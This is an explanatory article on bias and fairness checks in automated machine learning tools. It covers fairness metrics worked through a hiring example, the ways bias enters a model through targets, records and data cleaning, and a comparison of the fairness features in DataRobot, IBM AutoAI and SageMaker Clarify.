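# Bias and fairness checks in automated machine learning tools

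## How automated tools build a model, and how group fairness is measured

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software takes a dataset and a performance measure and automatically searches for a predictive model that performs well. A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that uses what an organisation knows about a person to guess something it does not yet know, such as whether an applicant will do well in a job or whether a borrower will repay. Building a model by hand takes a specialist, who cleans the data, picks a type of model, adjusts its settings and tests the result. AutoML tools do most of that work after a few clicks or a few lines of code, so people with no training in statistics can build models.

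Some of these models help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. A model can be accurate overall and still select women less often than men, or overlook good candidates from one ethnic group more often than from another. Several AutoML tools therefore include a fairness check, a calculation that compares the model's results across groups. The tools run this check after they finish searching for a model.

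### From a table to a ranked list of models

The tool needs a table, the name of the column to predict, and a performance measure. Each row represents a person and each column a fact about that person. The column to predict holds outcomes the organisation already knows, such as how past applicants turned out. Often the user supplies only the table and the column name, because the tool has a default performance measure. IBM's *Building an AutoAI model* describes the steps for AutoAI, a point-and-click product. The user uploads a file, chooses the column to predict and clicks "Run Experiment". If that column has two possible values, AutoAI treats the task as binary classification (a yes-or-no prediction) and ranks models by accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. It also reserves 10% of the rows as held-out data, to test the model on people whose data was not used in training.

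The click starts a series of steps, beginning with cleaning the table. Engineers call the whole series, from raw data to prediction, a pipeline. IBM's *AutoAI overview* advertises the process as requiring "no coding". By default, according to IBM's *AutoAI implementation details*, AutoAI fills gaps in a column of numbers with the column's mean and gaps in a column of categories with the most frequent category. It then tries a range of learning algorithms on small samples of the data and gives larger samples to the ones that do well. For classification, the default list has twelve algorithms, including decision trees and logistic regression. AutoAI builds four pipelines for the winning algorithm: one with standard settings, one with tuned settings, one with new columns computed from the old ones (the sum of a person's separate loans, for instance), and one with both tuned settings and new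 columns. These appear on a leaderboard, and the user saves one of them as the model.

A code library does much the same with less on screen. AutoGluon, an open-source library for the Python programming language, needs two lines of code, one to load the software and one to name the column to predict and supply the file. Its tutorial shows a complete run from 31 October 2026, which uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The library inferred from the two values in the column that this was a yes-or-no task, chose accuracy as the measure, trained on 800 rows and kept 200 for validation. It fitted eleven models and then a weighted combination of four of them, all in under 15 seconds. The combination scored highest, with 87.5% accuracy on the 200 validation rows. On 9,769 new rows its accuracy was 85.3%, slightly below that of one of its own components.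 Such a drop is normal, because the highest score on 200 rows is partly due to luck. Sex and race were among the fourteen input columns, but the final evaluation lists seven performance figures for the population as a whole and none for women, men or any ethnic group.

Tools differ in how they search; AutoGluon relies more on combining models than on tuning them. The problem itself has a standard form, which Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fairness be Automated?*, a survey of fairness in AutoML, write as follows (apart from the choice of letters):

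$$(p^{*}, \lambda^{*}) \in \underset{p \in \mathcal{P},\ \lambda \in \Lambda_{p}}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\left(p_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $p$ is one method from $\mathcal{P}$, the set of methods that the tool may try. A method can be a single learning algorithm or, as *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) points out, a full pipeline with its cleaning steps. $\Lambda_{p}$ is the set of settings that $p$ allows, such as the number of trees in a model made of decision trees; $\lambda$ is one choice of settings, and $p_{\lambda}$ is the method run with that choice. The tool divides the table $D$ into a training part and a test part in $k$ different ways, numbered by $i$. $L$ is the loss, a number that shrinks as predictions improve. It is typically the share of wrong predictions on the test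 part after training on the training part. The sum and the fraction $1/k$ average the loss over the $k$ divisions. "Arg min" means the method and settings with the smallest average, and the stars mark that pair. With a single division, as in the census run, $k$ is 1.

The formula has no term for groups of people. When the loss is the share of wrong predictions, an error about a woman counts the same as an error about a man, and the loss does not record how errors are split between the groups. As Weerts and colleagues stress, AutoML mostly covers the modelling stage of a project, so the search does not include choosing what to predict, collecting the data or deciding how people use the predictions.

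### Who uses these tools

Vendors market AutoML to non-experts as well as experts. Microsoft's *Describe Azure Machine Learning AutoML* offers the technology to users "no matter their data science expertise". *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (2024) lists as one benefit that AutoML empowers "citizen data scientists", people who build models without extensive machine learning expertise. Narayanan's doctoral thesis on AutoML in hiring, *Designing for Ethical AI* (2025), describes how human-resources managers can use the tools to screen résumés, predict which employees will leave and inform promotions. In *The use of cloud based machine learning to predict outcome*, clinicians at a hospital in southern India used Google's AutoML service to predict how patients would fare after a bleed in the brain, and said that physicians with no programming knowledge could build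 such a model.

Studies that interviewed people inside companies found more expert users. For *AutoML in The Wild*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people who used AutoML at work. One was a marketing manager at a small agency, nearly all the others were software engineers, researchers or data scientists, and everyone had at least two years of experience with machine learning. Only one of the 29 interviewees in *Fits and Starts* (2021) came close to being a citizen data scientist, but that study aimed to recruit data scientists, analysts and their managers, so few novices would be expected. Neither sample can show what share of all users lacks training. The interviews are better evidence of what people build. In *Whither AutoML?* (2021), one participant used a commercial tool for credit scoring and another analysed medical claims to refer patients to healthcare programmes.

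Point-and-click products and code libraries may search for models in similar ways, but they are very different to use for a non-expert, meaning someone with no training in statistics or machine learning. A product shows its options on a screen, while a library requires users to know that a function exists before they can call it, and to program whatever the library does not compute. *LightAutoDS-Tab* (2025) concludes that AutoML libraries remain limited to experienced data scientists, mainly because they are complicated to configure. Narayanan compared four point-and-click tools with four code libraries and found that the libraries gave especially little support for comparing groups, so users often had to write their own code or use a separate package to check fairness.

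An easier interface does not replace knowledge of machine learning. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) argues that users of the commercial platforms still need a basic grasp of machine learning concepts. Some experimental evidence comes from *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (Detjen, Finster and colleagues, 2026), in which 18 beginners, most of them technically trained, built models in both a visual no-code environment and an ordinary code notebook. They enjoyed the visual version more, but their workload and acceptance of the tool did not differ significantly between the two. In a companion study, the same people planned an experiment before and after receiving structured written guidance. Their overall plans improved, but their scores on a quiz about specific methodological choices did not improve significantly. Picking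 a fairness metric is a choice of this kind. The sample was small, and everyone worked without the guidance first, so practice may explain part of the improvement in their plans. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs*, a clinical study on Google's platform, lists assessing bias among the tasks that still require expertise when nobody has to write code.

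### A hiring model and two groups

Suppose that a firm has used an AutoML tool to build a model that screens job applicants. It receives 1,000 applications from group A, of whom 500 are suitable for the job, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 300 are. In both groups the model selects 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones. The results, in a layout that statisticians call a confusion matrix, look like this:

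| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, selected (true positives, TP) | 400 | 240 |
| Suitable, rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 60 |
| Unsuitable, selected (false positives, FP) | 100 | 140 |
| Unsuitable, rejected (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 560 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The protected attribute is the characteristic that separates the groups, such as sex, ethnicity or age. The favourable outcome is the prediction that the person concerned would want, here "select". In this table it is also what the software treats as the "positive" result, but the two can differ. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference*, the documentation of a commercial AutoML platform, gives the example of a loan model whose positive result is "will default". Many checks also use one group as the basis for comparison. IBM's *AutoAI glossary* defines the reference group as the one that the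 user considers most likely to receive the positive result, and the monitored group as the one whose results the user compares with the reference group's. Here, group A is the reference group and group B is the monitored group.

The base rate is the share of a group whose recorded true outcome is favourable, (TP + FN) divided by the size of the group. It is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and it does not depend on the model the tool builds. The selection rate is the share of a group to which the model gives the favourable outcome, (TP + FP) divided by the size of the group. The model selects 500 people from group A and 380 from group B, so the selection rates are 50% and 38%.

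A fairness metric measures how much such a statistic differs between groups. In the usual notation, $R = 1$ means that the model selects a person, $Y = 1$ means that the person is actually suitable, and $G$ is the person's group. $P(R=1 \mid G=a)$ is the probability that the model selects a member of group $a$.

**Demographic parity** means equal selection rates:

$$P(R=1 \mid G=a) = P(R=1 \mid G=b)$$

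The hiring model violates demographic parity because it selects 50% of one group and 38% of the other. The condition does not depend on $Y$, an applicant's suitability. As Weerts and colleagues point out, even a perfect predictor therefore violates it when base rates differ. A model that selected every suitable applicant and nobody else would select 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a wider gap than the hiring model's. The metric also has several other names, which can confuse people who switch between tools. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, from the guide to an open-source fairness library, lists "statistical parity", "independence" and "disparate impact", and DataRobot calls it "proportional parity".

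**Equal opportunity** looks only at people who are in fact suitable and requires the model to select them equally often in every group:

$$P(R=1 \mid Y=1, G=a) = P(R=1 \mid Y=1, G=b)$$

Equal opportunity compares the true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), across groups. The rate is 400/500 in group A and 240/300 in group B, or 80% in both, so the model satisfies equal opportunity exactly.

**Equalized odds** adds a condition about the unsuitable applicants. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), must be equal as well:

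$$P(R=1 \mid Y=0, G=a) = P(R=1 \mid Y=0, G=b)$$

That rate is 100/500 in group A and 140/700 in group B, 20% in both. The model passes again.

**Predictive parity** turns the question round and starts from the people whom the model selected. Those selected should turn out to be right choices equally often in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=1, G=b)$$

Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is 400/500, or 80%, in group A and 240/380, or 63%, in group B. The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, and wrongly selects 20% of the unsuitable applicants in each. But group B has 700 unsuitable applicants, against 500 in group A, and fewer suitable ones. An employer who looks only at the people selected will therefore see more unsuitable people from group B.

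| Metric | What must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 50% | 38% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Predictive parity | Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 63% |

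The metrics differ mainly in their denominators. Demographic parity divides by everyone in the group, equal opportunity by the suitable applicants, and predictive parity by the selected applicants. As a result, one model passes two of these checks and fails the other two in a single test on one set of applicants. The metrics can conflict like this no matter how carefully the tool computes them.

DataRobot offers a few more variants. "Equal parity" compares the number of people selected instead of the share, 500 against 380 here. Another variant measures how often a rejection was correct, TN / (TN + FN), which is 80% in group A and 90% in group B. "Prediction balance" compares the groups' average model scores, before they are turned into yes or no, among people with the same true outcome. We can't calculate it from the hiring table, which doesn't include scores.

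### Differences and ratios

A tool usually condenses two rates into one number, and it can do so by subtraction or by division. The difference between the selection rates is 50% − 38% = 12 percentage points, and zero would mean parity. The disparate impact ratio is the monitored group's selection rate divided by the reference group's:

$$\frac{P(R=1 \mid G=b)}{P(R=1 \mid G=a)} = \frac{0.38}{0.50} = 0.76$$

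Parity is a ratio of 1, and a tool typically reports bias when the ratio falls below a fairness threshold, often 0.8. In DataRobot's example of 100 applicants, an imaginary model hires 60 of 70 men (86%) and 5 of 30 women (17%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is about 0.19.

With more than two groups, the tool needs a rule for choosing which rates to compare. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines the difference as the largest selection rate minus the smallest, and the ratio as the smallest divided by the largest. DataRobot divides each group's rate by the highest one. The ratio cannot exceed 1 under either rule, but it can if the user names the reference group in advance. With group B as the reference, the hiring model's ratio would be 0.50/0.38, or 1.32.

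Differences and ratios can give quite different impressions of the same model. The hiring model selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a difference of 12 points and a ratio of 0.76. Selection rates of 5% and 3.8% have the same ratio but differ by only 1.2 points, which in groups of 1,000 means 12 fewer people selected instead of 120. Rates of 90% and 78% also differ by 12 points, but their ratio is 0.87. The ratio also changes if one counts rejections instead of selections. The hiring model rejects 50% of group A and 62% of group B, which is still a difference of 12 points, but the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger is 0.81. Both the difference and the ratio are hard to interpret without the two rates beside them. The other metrics can be compared in the same way. The model's precision differs by 17 points between the groups, a ratio of 0.79, and its true positive rates are equal,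 with a difference of zero and a ratio of 1.

The ranking that produced the model contains none of this information. The hiring model is right about 800 of the 1,000 people in each group, so its accuracy is 80%. A second model on the same leaderboard could have the same accuracy in each group but select 450 of the 500 suitable applicants and 150 of the 500 unsuitable ones in group A, and 150 of the 300 suitable applicants and 50 of the 700 unsuitable ones in group B. Its selection rates would be 60% and 20%, a ratio of 0.33, and it would find 90% of the suitable people in group A but only half of those in group B. A search that minimises the share of wrong predictions would rank the two models equally.

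All the metrics so far compare groups. Individual fairness instead requires a model to treat similar people alike, regardless of group. To measure it, someone must first define which people count as similar for the task. Weerts and colleagues note that definitions of individual fairness differ mainly on that point. The checks in AutoML products mostly compare groups, as do all eight metrics that DataRobot defines.

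## How bias enters an automatically built model

The hiring model selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B. A gap like this can come from the people who set up the project, the records they feed into the tool, or assumptions built into how the tool cleans data and ranks models. Software could find some of these causes in the data, such as a group with very few rows. Others show up only when someone splits the trained model's results by group. A few appear in neither the data nor the results, so a model can pass every check and still treat one group badly.

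### Human decisions before the search

People decide what to predict, whose records to include and what to do with the predictions before the tool builds a model. The choice of what to predict matters most, because the tool treats the column that holds this outcome, often called the target or label, as the truth. Organisations rarely have a column for the thing they care about. An employer wants to know who will be good at the job, but its files contain past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, and prejudice can affect both.

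A well-documented case comes from American health care, where health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to predict who needs one. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

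The product did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year as a proxy for medical need. Sicker people generally cost more, but at the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other barriers, such as transport, childcare and work, and to differences in trust and in how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black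 share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The usual checks would have missed this. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so they passed it about 1.6 times as often as White patients. A tool that reports bias when the disparate impact ratio falls below 0.8 would have reported none. Comparing predicted with actual costs would also have missed the problem, because Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the costs were also close in the top 5%. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the score with a different measure, the patients' health. The product's inputs included diagnosis codes, so some of the evidence was in its own table. But no column recorded that the programme was meant for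 illness and not for spending, and software would have needed that information to find the problem.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
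|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted reasonably well, and each target was defensible, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. The company that made the product repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers switched to a target that combined health and cost but kept the same inputs and training process, that excess fell 84%, to 7,758. An AutoML user can make the same change by choosing a different target column, if the data has a better one and the user knows to look for it.

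Bias from the choice of records can be just as hard to detect. An employer learns how people perform in a job only if it hires them, so a table of past employees leaves out rejected applicants, and software cannot count them from the table. If earlier recruiters held group B to a stricter standard, the members of group B in the table will be unusually strong candidates, and their base rate may even be higher than group A's. Using the model can make this bias worse, because its decisions affect which records the organisation collects next. If it rejects most of group B, the next table will contain few outcomes for that group.

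The data table does not record what an organisation does with the predictions. In an example from Weerts and colleagues, a municipality could use machine learning to look for fraud in welfare applications, or to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Both projects might use much the same records, with very different consequences for the people in them. The people who act on a score also affect the outcome. In the health-care case, doctors could overrule the software, but their judgement corrected very little of the bias. The patients who ended up in the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, at the rates at which people actually enrolled.

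### Bias in the records

Records can be biased even when the target is sensible and the table includes the right people. Researchers distinguish several ways this happens.

**Historical bias** means that the records reflect past injustice. People from poorer backgrounds, for example, have often had less access to good schooling, so fewer of them may qualify for jobs that require it. A model trained on accurate records of such applicants will learn to select fewer of them. This bias often shows up as a difference in base rates between groups. In the hiring example, 50% of group A and 30% of group B are suitable, and software can compute both figures before it trains a model.

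**Measurement bias** occurs when a column does not properly capture what it is supposed to measure. US courts have used models that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and developers sometimes train them on arrest records. Arrests cover only some crimes and depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop, so two people who behave identically can have different records. The health-care product had the same problem, since cost was a poor measure of need for one group in particular.

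A biased label can make an unfair model look fair. In the hiring table, the model selects 80% of the suitable applicants in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. Suppose the interviewers who recorded suitability wrongly marked 100 suitable members of group B as unsuitable, so the table shows 300 suitable applicants in that group when there are really 400. The model selects 240 of the 300. If it treats the other 100 like everyone else marked unsuitable, it selects 20% of them, or 20. Its real true positive rate in group B is then 260/400, or 65%, but the check still gives 80% because it uses the interviewers' labels.

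Group B's 30% might be accurate and reflect unequal schooling, or it might result from unfair interviews, and the base rates would look the same either way. Weerts and colleagues suggest that tools could flag unequal base rates as a possible sign of historical or measurement bias, but they stress that someone has to infer measurement bias from the context, which in practice means asking who filled in the column and how.

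Some programs search for wrong labels. One of them, cleanlab, uses a model's predictions to estimate which recorded outcomes are probably mistakes. Such a program can pick out a label that doesn't fit the pattern in the rest of the data, but it is much less suited to finding consistent prejudice, because if interviewers regularly mark down group B, their marks are part of the pattern. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, ran cleanlab on five public datasets about income, credit and heart disease. In most comparisons it flagged a larger share of labels in the privileged group than in the disadvantaged one. That could mean the privileged group's labels are less accurate, or that the program mainly detects the kinds of error that affect the majority. Nobody has a copy of these datasets with verified labels,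 so the researchers could not tell which.

**Representation bias** means that the table has too few members of a group for a model to make accurate predictions about them. Facial recognition systems failed more often on darker-skinned women, who were underrepresented in the photographs. Software can easily find small groups by counting rows. In the census dataset that many fairness studies use, the smallest racial category makes up 0.8% of the records. A random sample of 800 rows, the number AutoGluon trained on in its census tutorial, would contain about six people from that category.

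Two groups can have the same number of rows in the training data while the inputs are less informative for one of them. For example, years of continuous employment may predict performance well for people who have never taken a career break and poorly for people who have. The model will then make more errors for the second group. Counting the rows in each group would not reveal this, but splitting the results by group would.

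Missing values are another sign of possible bias that software can count. Guha and colleagues found that rows from the disadvantaged group had missing values more often in four of six comparisons by sex, race or age. Finding missing values is simple, but the tool must then handle them.

### What cleaning does to different groups

Many learning algorithms cannot handle an empty cell, so a tool either deletes the row or fills the gap with a guess, which statisticians call imputation. How good the guess is depends on why the value is missing. Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), in *Still More Shades of Null*, explain the standard distinction with a table of job applicants, some of whose salaries are missing. If $X$ is the full data and $R$ marks which cells are empty, there are three possibilities:

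- *Missing completely at random:* $P(R \mid X) = P(R)$. A clerk lost some of the salaries, and the loss has nothing to do with the applicants.
- *Missing at random:* $P(R \mid X) = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$, where $X_{\text{obs}}$ is the part of the data that the table does contain. Women withhold their salary more often than men because they suspect pay discrimination, and the table has a column for sex.
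- *Missing not at random:* $P(R \mid X) \neq P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. Applicants with low salaries withhold them in the hope of a better offer, so the gap depends on the very number that is missing.

By default, AutoAI fills every gap in a numeric column with the column's mean, which works best in the first situation. In the other two, it can distort one group's data more than another's. Everyone with a missing salary, for example, gets the same value, so the model can no longer use salary to tell those people apart. If most of them are women, the model loses more information about women. Deleting their rows instead shrinks the group and may leave an unrepresentative part of it. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warned early on that either approach can bias the sample, although machine learning libraries often apply one of them by default.

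Cleaning steps that look for outliers, meaning unusually high or low values, can also affect groups differently. A common rule finds the range that contains the middle half of the values and flags anything more than 1.5 times that range's width above or below it. Suppose the middle half of a workforce works 40 to 45 hours a week. The rule flags everyone who works less than 32.5 hours, including every half-time worker. If most of these people are women, replacing their hours with the average will mainly falsify women's records.

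Guha and colleagues measured how such repairs affect accuracy and fairness. Using the same five datasets and three types of model, they compared models trained on repaired data with models trained on unrepaired data. For each combination of dataset, model type, error type and repair method, they trained 100 models on different samples and splits, 26,400 in all. They then tested whether accuracy and two measures of fairness, equal opportunity and predictive parity, had changed significantly. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which each measure improved or worsened when groups differed by a single attribute, such as sex. In the rest, the change was not significant.

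| Repair | Accuracy: better / worse | Equal opportunity: better / worse | Predictive parity: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling missing values | 44% / 13% | 15% / 37% | 31% / 22% |
| Replacing outliers | 22% / 48% | 4% / 49% | 15% / 24% |
| Flipping labels that cleanlab flagged | 62% / 24% | 81% / 5% | 33% / 48% |

Filling in missing values rarely hurt accuracy, so an automated tool that chooses its cleaning steps by accuracy would rarely reject it. Yet it worsened equal opportunity more than twice as often as it improved it. But when the researchers compared people privileged on two attributes with people disadvantaged on both, such as white men with Black women, it improved equal opportunity slightly more often than it worsened it. The label results need some caution because the researchers left the labels in the test data unchanged. An improvement in those results means better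 agreement with the recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased.

For categorical data such as occupation, the most helpful approach was to fill every gap with a placeholder like "missing", which improved fairness in 27 cases, against 22 for the alternative. A placeholder lets the model learn from the gap itself, which can be meaningful. In one census dataset, for example, occupation is empty for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them. AutoAI fills gaps with the most frequent category by default, which hides that information. The results were also grouped into 40 cases, each combining a dataset with one protected attribute, one type of error and one fairness metric. In 37 of them, at least one cleaning method did not worsen fairness, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. But users can find such a method only by trying several and comparing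 the results by group.

The comparison for missing values above gives partial evidence on whether to delete incomplete rows, because its unrepaired version deleted them from the training data. In that comparison, deleting the rows was often better for equal opportunity than repairing them. Nienkemper-Swanepoel and colleagues (2025) note that most researchers either delete such rows or use simple methods such as filling in the mean, and that little research has examined how this choice affects fairness.

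Arif Khan and colleagues argue against deleting rows with missing values. An earlier study by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had found that these rows seemed "fairer" than the rest, and Arif Khan and colleagues take this to mean that leaving those people out can make a model less fair. Deletion also has a practical limit, because an employer that drops incomplete rows from its training data must still decide about applicants who leave a question blank. The tool then has to fill in the missing answers for a model trained only on complete applications.

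Their study suggests that no general rule will settle the dispute. They removed values from seven complete datasets, so that they knew the true ones, and where possible removed more from disadvantaged groups. They then tested 15 ways of handling the gaps with six types of model, for a total of 29,736 pipelines. No method was best for every kind of missingness, and filling gaps equally accurately for every group did not reliably make the final model fairer. Users therefore could not tell whether a model treats women and men equally just from how well a tool had filled the gaps for each. This study and the one by Guha and colleagues both used public benchmark datasets, and neither tested the default cleaning of a commercial AutoML product, so their results are a poor guide to how often a particular tool causes harm.

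### One rule for everyone, and one number for the ranking

After cleaning the data, the tool trains its models, most of which apply a single rule to everybody. This can cause aggregation bias. For example, if a long employment gap is a bad sign in one group but usually means parental leave in another, a single rule about gaps will misjudge one of the groups. Regularisation, a setting that keeps a model simple so that it does not memorise quirks of the training data, can add to this bias. When regularisation is strong, a model may learn the majority's pattern and treat a small group's different pattern as a quirk. In some tuning experiments, however, stronger regularisation often improved fairness scores.

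The final step is the leaderboard. Suppose that group B makes up 10% of the data and the tool has built two pipelines. On 1,000 test applicants, they perform as follows:

| | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline 1 | 810 right (90%) | 60 right (60%) | 870 right (87.0%) |
| Pipeline 2 | 783 right (87%) | 85 right (85%) | 868 right (86.8%) |

The tool picks pipeline 1. It makes two fewer mistakes in total, but it is wrong about 40 of the 100 people in group B, and pipeline 2 is wrong about only 15. Overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size:

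$$\text{overall accuracy} = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy}_A + 0.1 \times \text{accuracy}_B$$

With these weights, a gain of one percentage point in group A cancels a loss of nine points in group B. The smaller the group, the less its errors count. If the tool gave both groups equal weight, pipeline 2 would score higher, at 86% to 75%.

Pipeline 1's lead is also too small to mean much. On 1,000 people, an accuracy of about 87% typically varies by around one point by chance, and the two pipelines are 0.2 points apart, so another set of test applicants could easily reverse their order. The 25-point difference in group B is much larger than chance would normally produce, even with only 100 people.

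Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, ran two versions of the same AutoML system on three public datasets about income, credit cards and bank marketing. One version scored pipelines only on predictive performance, using two measures that reward finding the positive cases. The other gave performance a weight of 0.8 and fairness a weight of 0.2. Everything else was identical, including the data, the available models and the 30-minute limit. With 30 repetitions and five splits of the data, each version produced 150 final pipelines per dataset.

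When the search optimized only predictive performance, predictions improved but the fairness metrics hardly changed. Optimizing for fairness as well led to different pipelines, with simpler models and less of the data. On average, fairness improved by 14.5% and predictive performance fell by 9.4%, but results varied widely between datasets. On the credit-card data, the largest gap in selection rates between subgroups fell from 49 to 34 percentage points, but the true positive rate also fell, from 37% to 26%. On the census data, the gap shrank by only about 4%.

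The experiment supports part of the worked example. Pipelines with smaller gaps were available, but the search did not select them because its score did not reward smaller gaps. However, the performance-only search mostly left the gaps unchanged, rather than steadily widening them as the example might suggest. Narrowing the gaps also lowered performance by much more than the 0.2 points between the two invented pipelines, so a user cannot assume that a pipeline further down the leaderboard will have smaller gaps and nearly the same performance.

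### What software could find

A tool could easily flag some of these problems before training, using only counts and averages for each group. But when Narayanan tested eight AutoML tools on hiring data, they relied heavily on users to detect bias. They also gave little help with deeper data problems such as proxy variables, which are inputs like a postcode that carry information about a protected attribute.

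The table below lists each source of bias and where it can appear. "Visible in the results" means a user could find the problem by splitting the model's results by group. These results are only as reliable as the recorded outcomes used as labels.

| Source of bias | Visible in the data | Visible in the results | Visible in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen target | | | Yes, unless someone compares it with another measure |
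| People missing from the records | | | Yes |
| Harmful use of the predictions | | | Yes |
| Historical bias | Often, as unequal base rates | Often, as unequal selection rates | |
| Biased label | Sometimes as unequal base rates, but not the cause | | Yes, the bias itself |
| Too few members of a group | Yes, as a low row count | Often, as more errors in that group | |
| Inputs that are less informative for one group | | Yes, as more errors in that group | |
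| More missing values in one group | Yes, as a count of empty cells | Sometimes | |
| Filling gaps or replacing outliers | | Yes, by comparing different cleaning methods | |
| One rule for all groups, or strong regularisation | | Yes, as more errors in one group | |
| Ranking by overall accuracy | | Yes, as accuracy for each group | |

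## Which bias checks the main tools contain

Many of these problems appear only when someone splits a model's results by group, which several AutoML products can do. A product can compare groups in the training data, in the finished model's predictions, and in the predictions the model makes after an organisation starts using it. In the hiring example, a check on the data would find that the base rates differ by 20 percentage points, and a check on the model would find that the selection rates differ by 12 points. Monitoring after release would show whether that 12-point gap grows or shrinks as new applications arrive.

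### Three products compared

The table compares DataRobot, IBM's AutoAI and SageMaker Clarify, Amazon's cloud service for checking bias. None of them checks for bias by default.

| | DataRobot | IBM AutoAI | SageMaker Clarify (closed to new customers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check examines | The model's predictions | The predictions of each pipeline | The training data and the model's predictions |
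| How it starts | The user fills in a tab under the advanced options | The user turns it on in the experiment settings | The user configures a separate job |
| Kinds of prediction | Yes-or-no only | Yes-or-no, several categories, or a number, but not time series | Predictions from tables |
| Mitigation | Yes, by weighting the training data or changing borderline predictions | Yes, by ranking pipelines on accuracy and disparate impact together | None among its listed outputs |
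| Monitoring after release | Yes | Yes, in a separate IBM service | Yes, through SageMaker Model Monitor, also closed to new customers |

According to DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness*, the user sets up the check after choosing the column to predict, by clicking "Show advanced options" and opening the fairness tab. There the user names up to ten protected attributes, says which outcome is favourable, picks a fairness metric (a questionnaire can suggest one) and sets a fairness threshold. A user who starts the search without opening that tab gets a leaderboard with no fairness results, but can add the check later. The check covers only binary classification. A firm that predicts applicants' future sales in dollars, or sorts them into "reject", "interview" and "hire", must first turn the prediction into a yes or no to use it.

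DataRobot also checks the data, but only after the user has picked a protected attribute for mitigation. It checks whether the attribute has too many missing values, whether any group is too small to support firm conclusions, and whether any combination of group and outcome is rare or absent, such as women with the positive outcome. In DataRobot's example of a small group, one ethnic group has seven members in a table of 10,000 rows. Warnings about these problems would also help users who never ask for mitigation.

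AutoAI handles more kinds of prediction. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* explains that the user can mark more than one outcome as favourable when the prediction has several categories, and a range of values when it is a number. AutoAI can also look for common protected attributes automatically. Once the user turns the check on, AutoAI calculates the disparate impact ratio for every pipeline, but the user has to select the ratio through a filter icon on the leaderboard to compare pipelines by it. The ratio compares only selection rates, whereas DataRobot also offers metrics that compare errors.

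Clarify was the only one of the three with a full set of measures for the data as well as the model. Its measures include the difference between groups' recorded outcomes and the difference between their predicted outcomes. As AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* describes it, the user configures a processing job, and the job calculates the metrics and writes a report. (AWS is Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business.)

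Esri's *Fairness in the Train Using AutoML tool* describes a fairness feature in ArcGIS, the company's mapping software. In a review of industry practice, Narayanan lists Google's AutoML among the platforms that are adding bias detection, and says Microsoft's Azure ML has interactive charts for comparing the fairness of models.

Product names change often enough to confuse people who follow older tutorials. According to IBM's *What's new*, the company renamed Watson Studio to watsonx.ai Studio and Watson Machine Learning to watsonx.ai Runtime on 21 November 2024, and some videos, notebooks and code samples may still use the old names.

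### Amazon's withdrawal

Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. According to AWS's *Clarify availability change*, existing customers can keep using it, and AWS will keep it secure and available but does not plan to add features. AWS gives no reason in the notice beyond "careful consideration".

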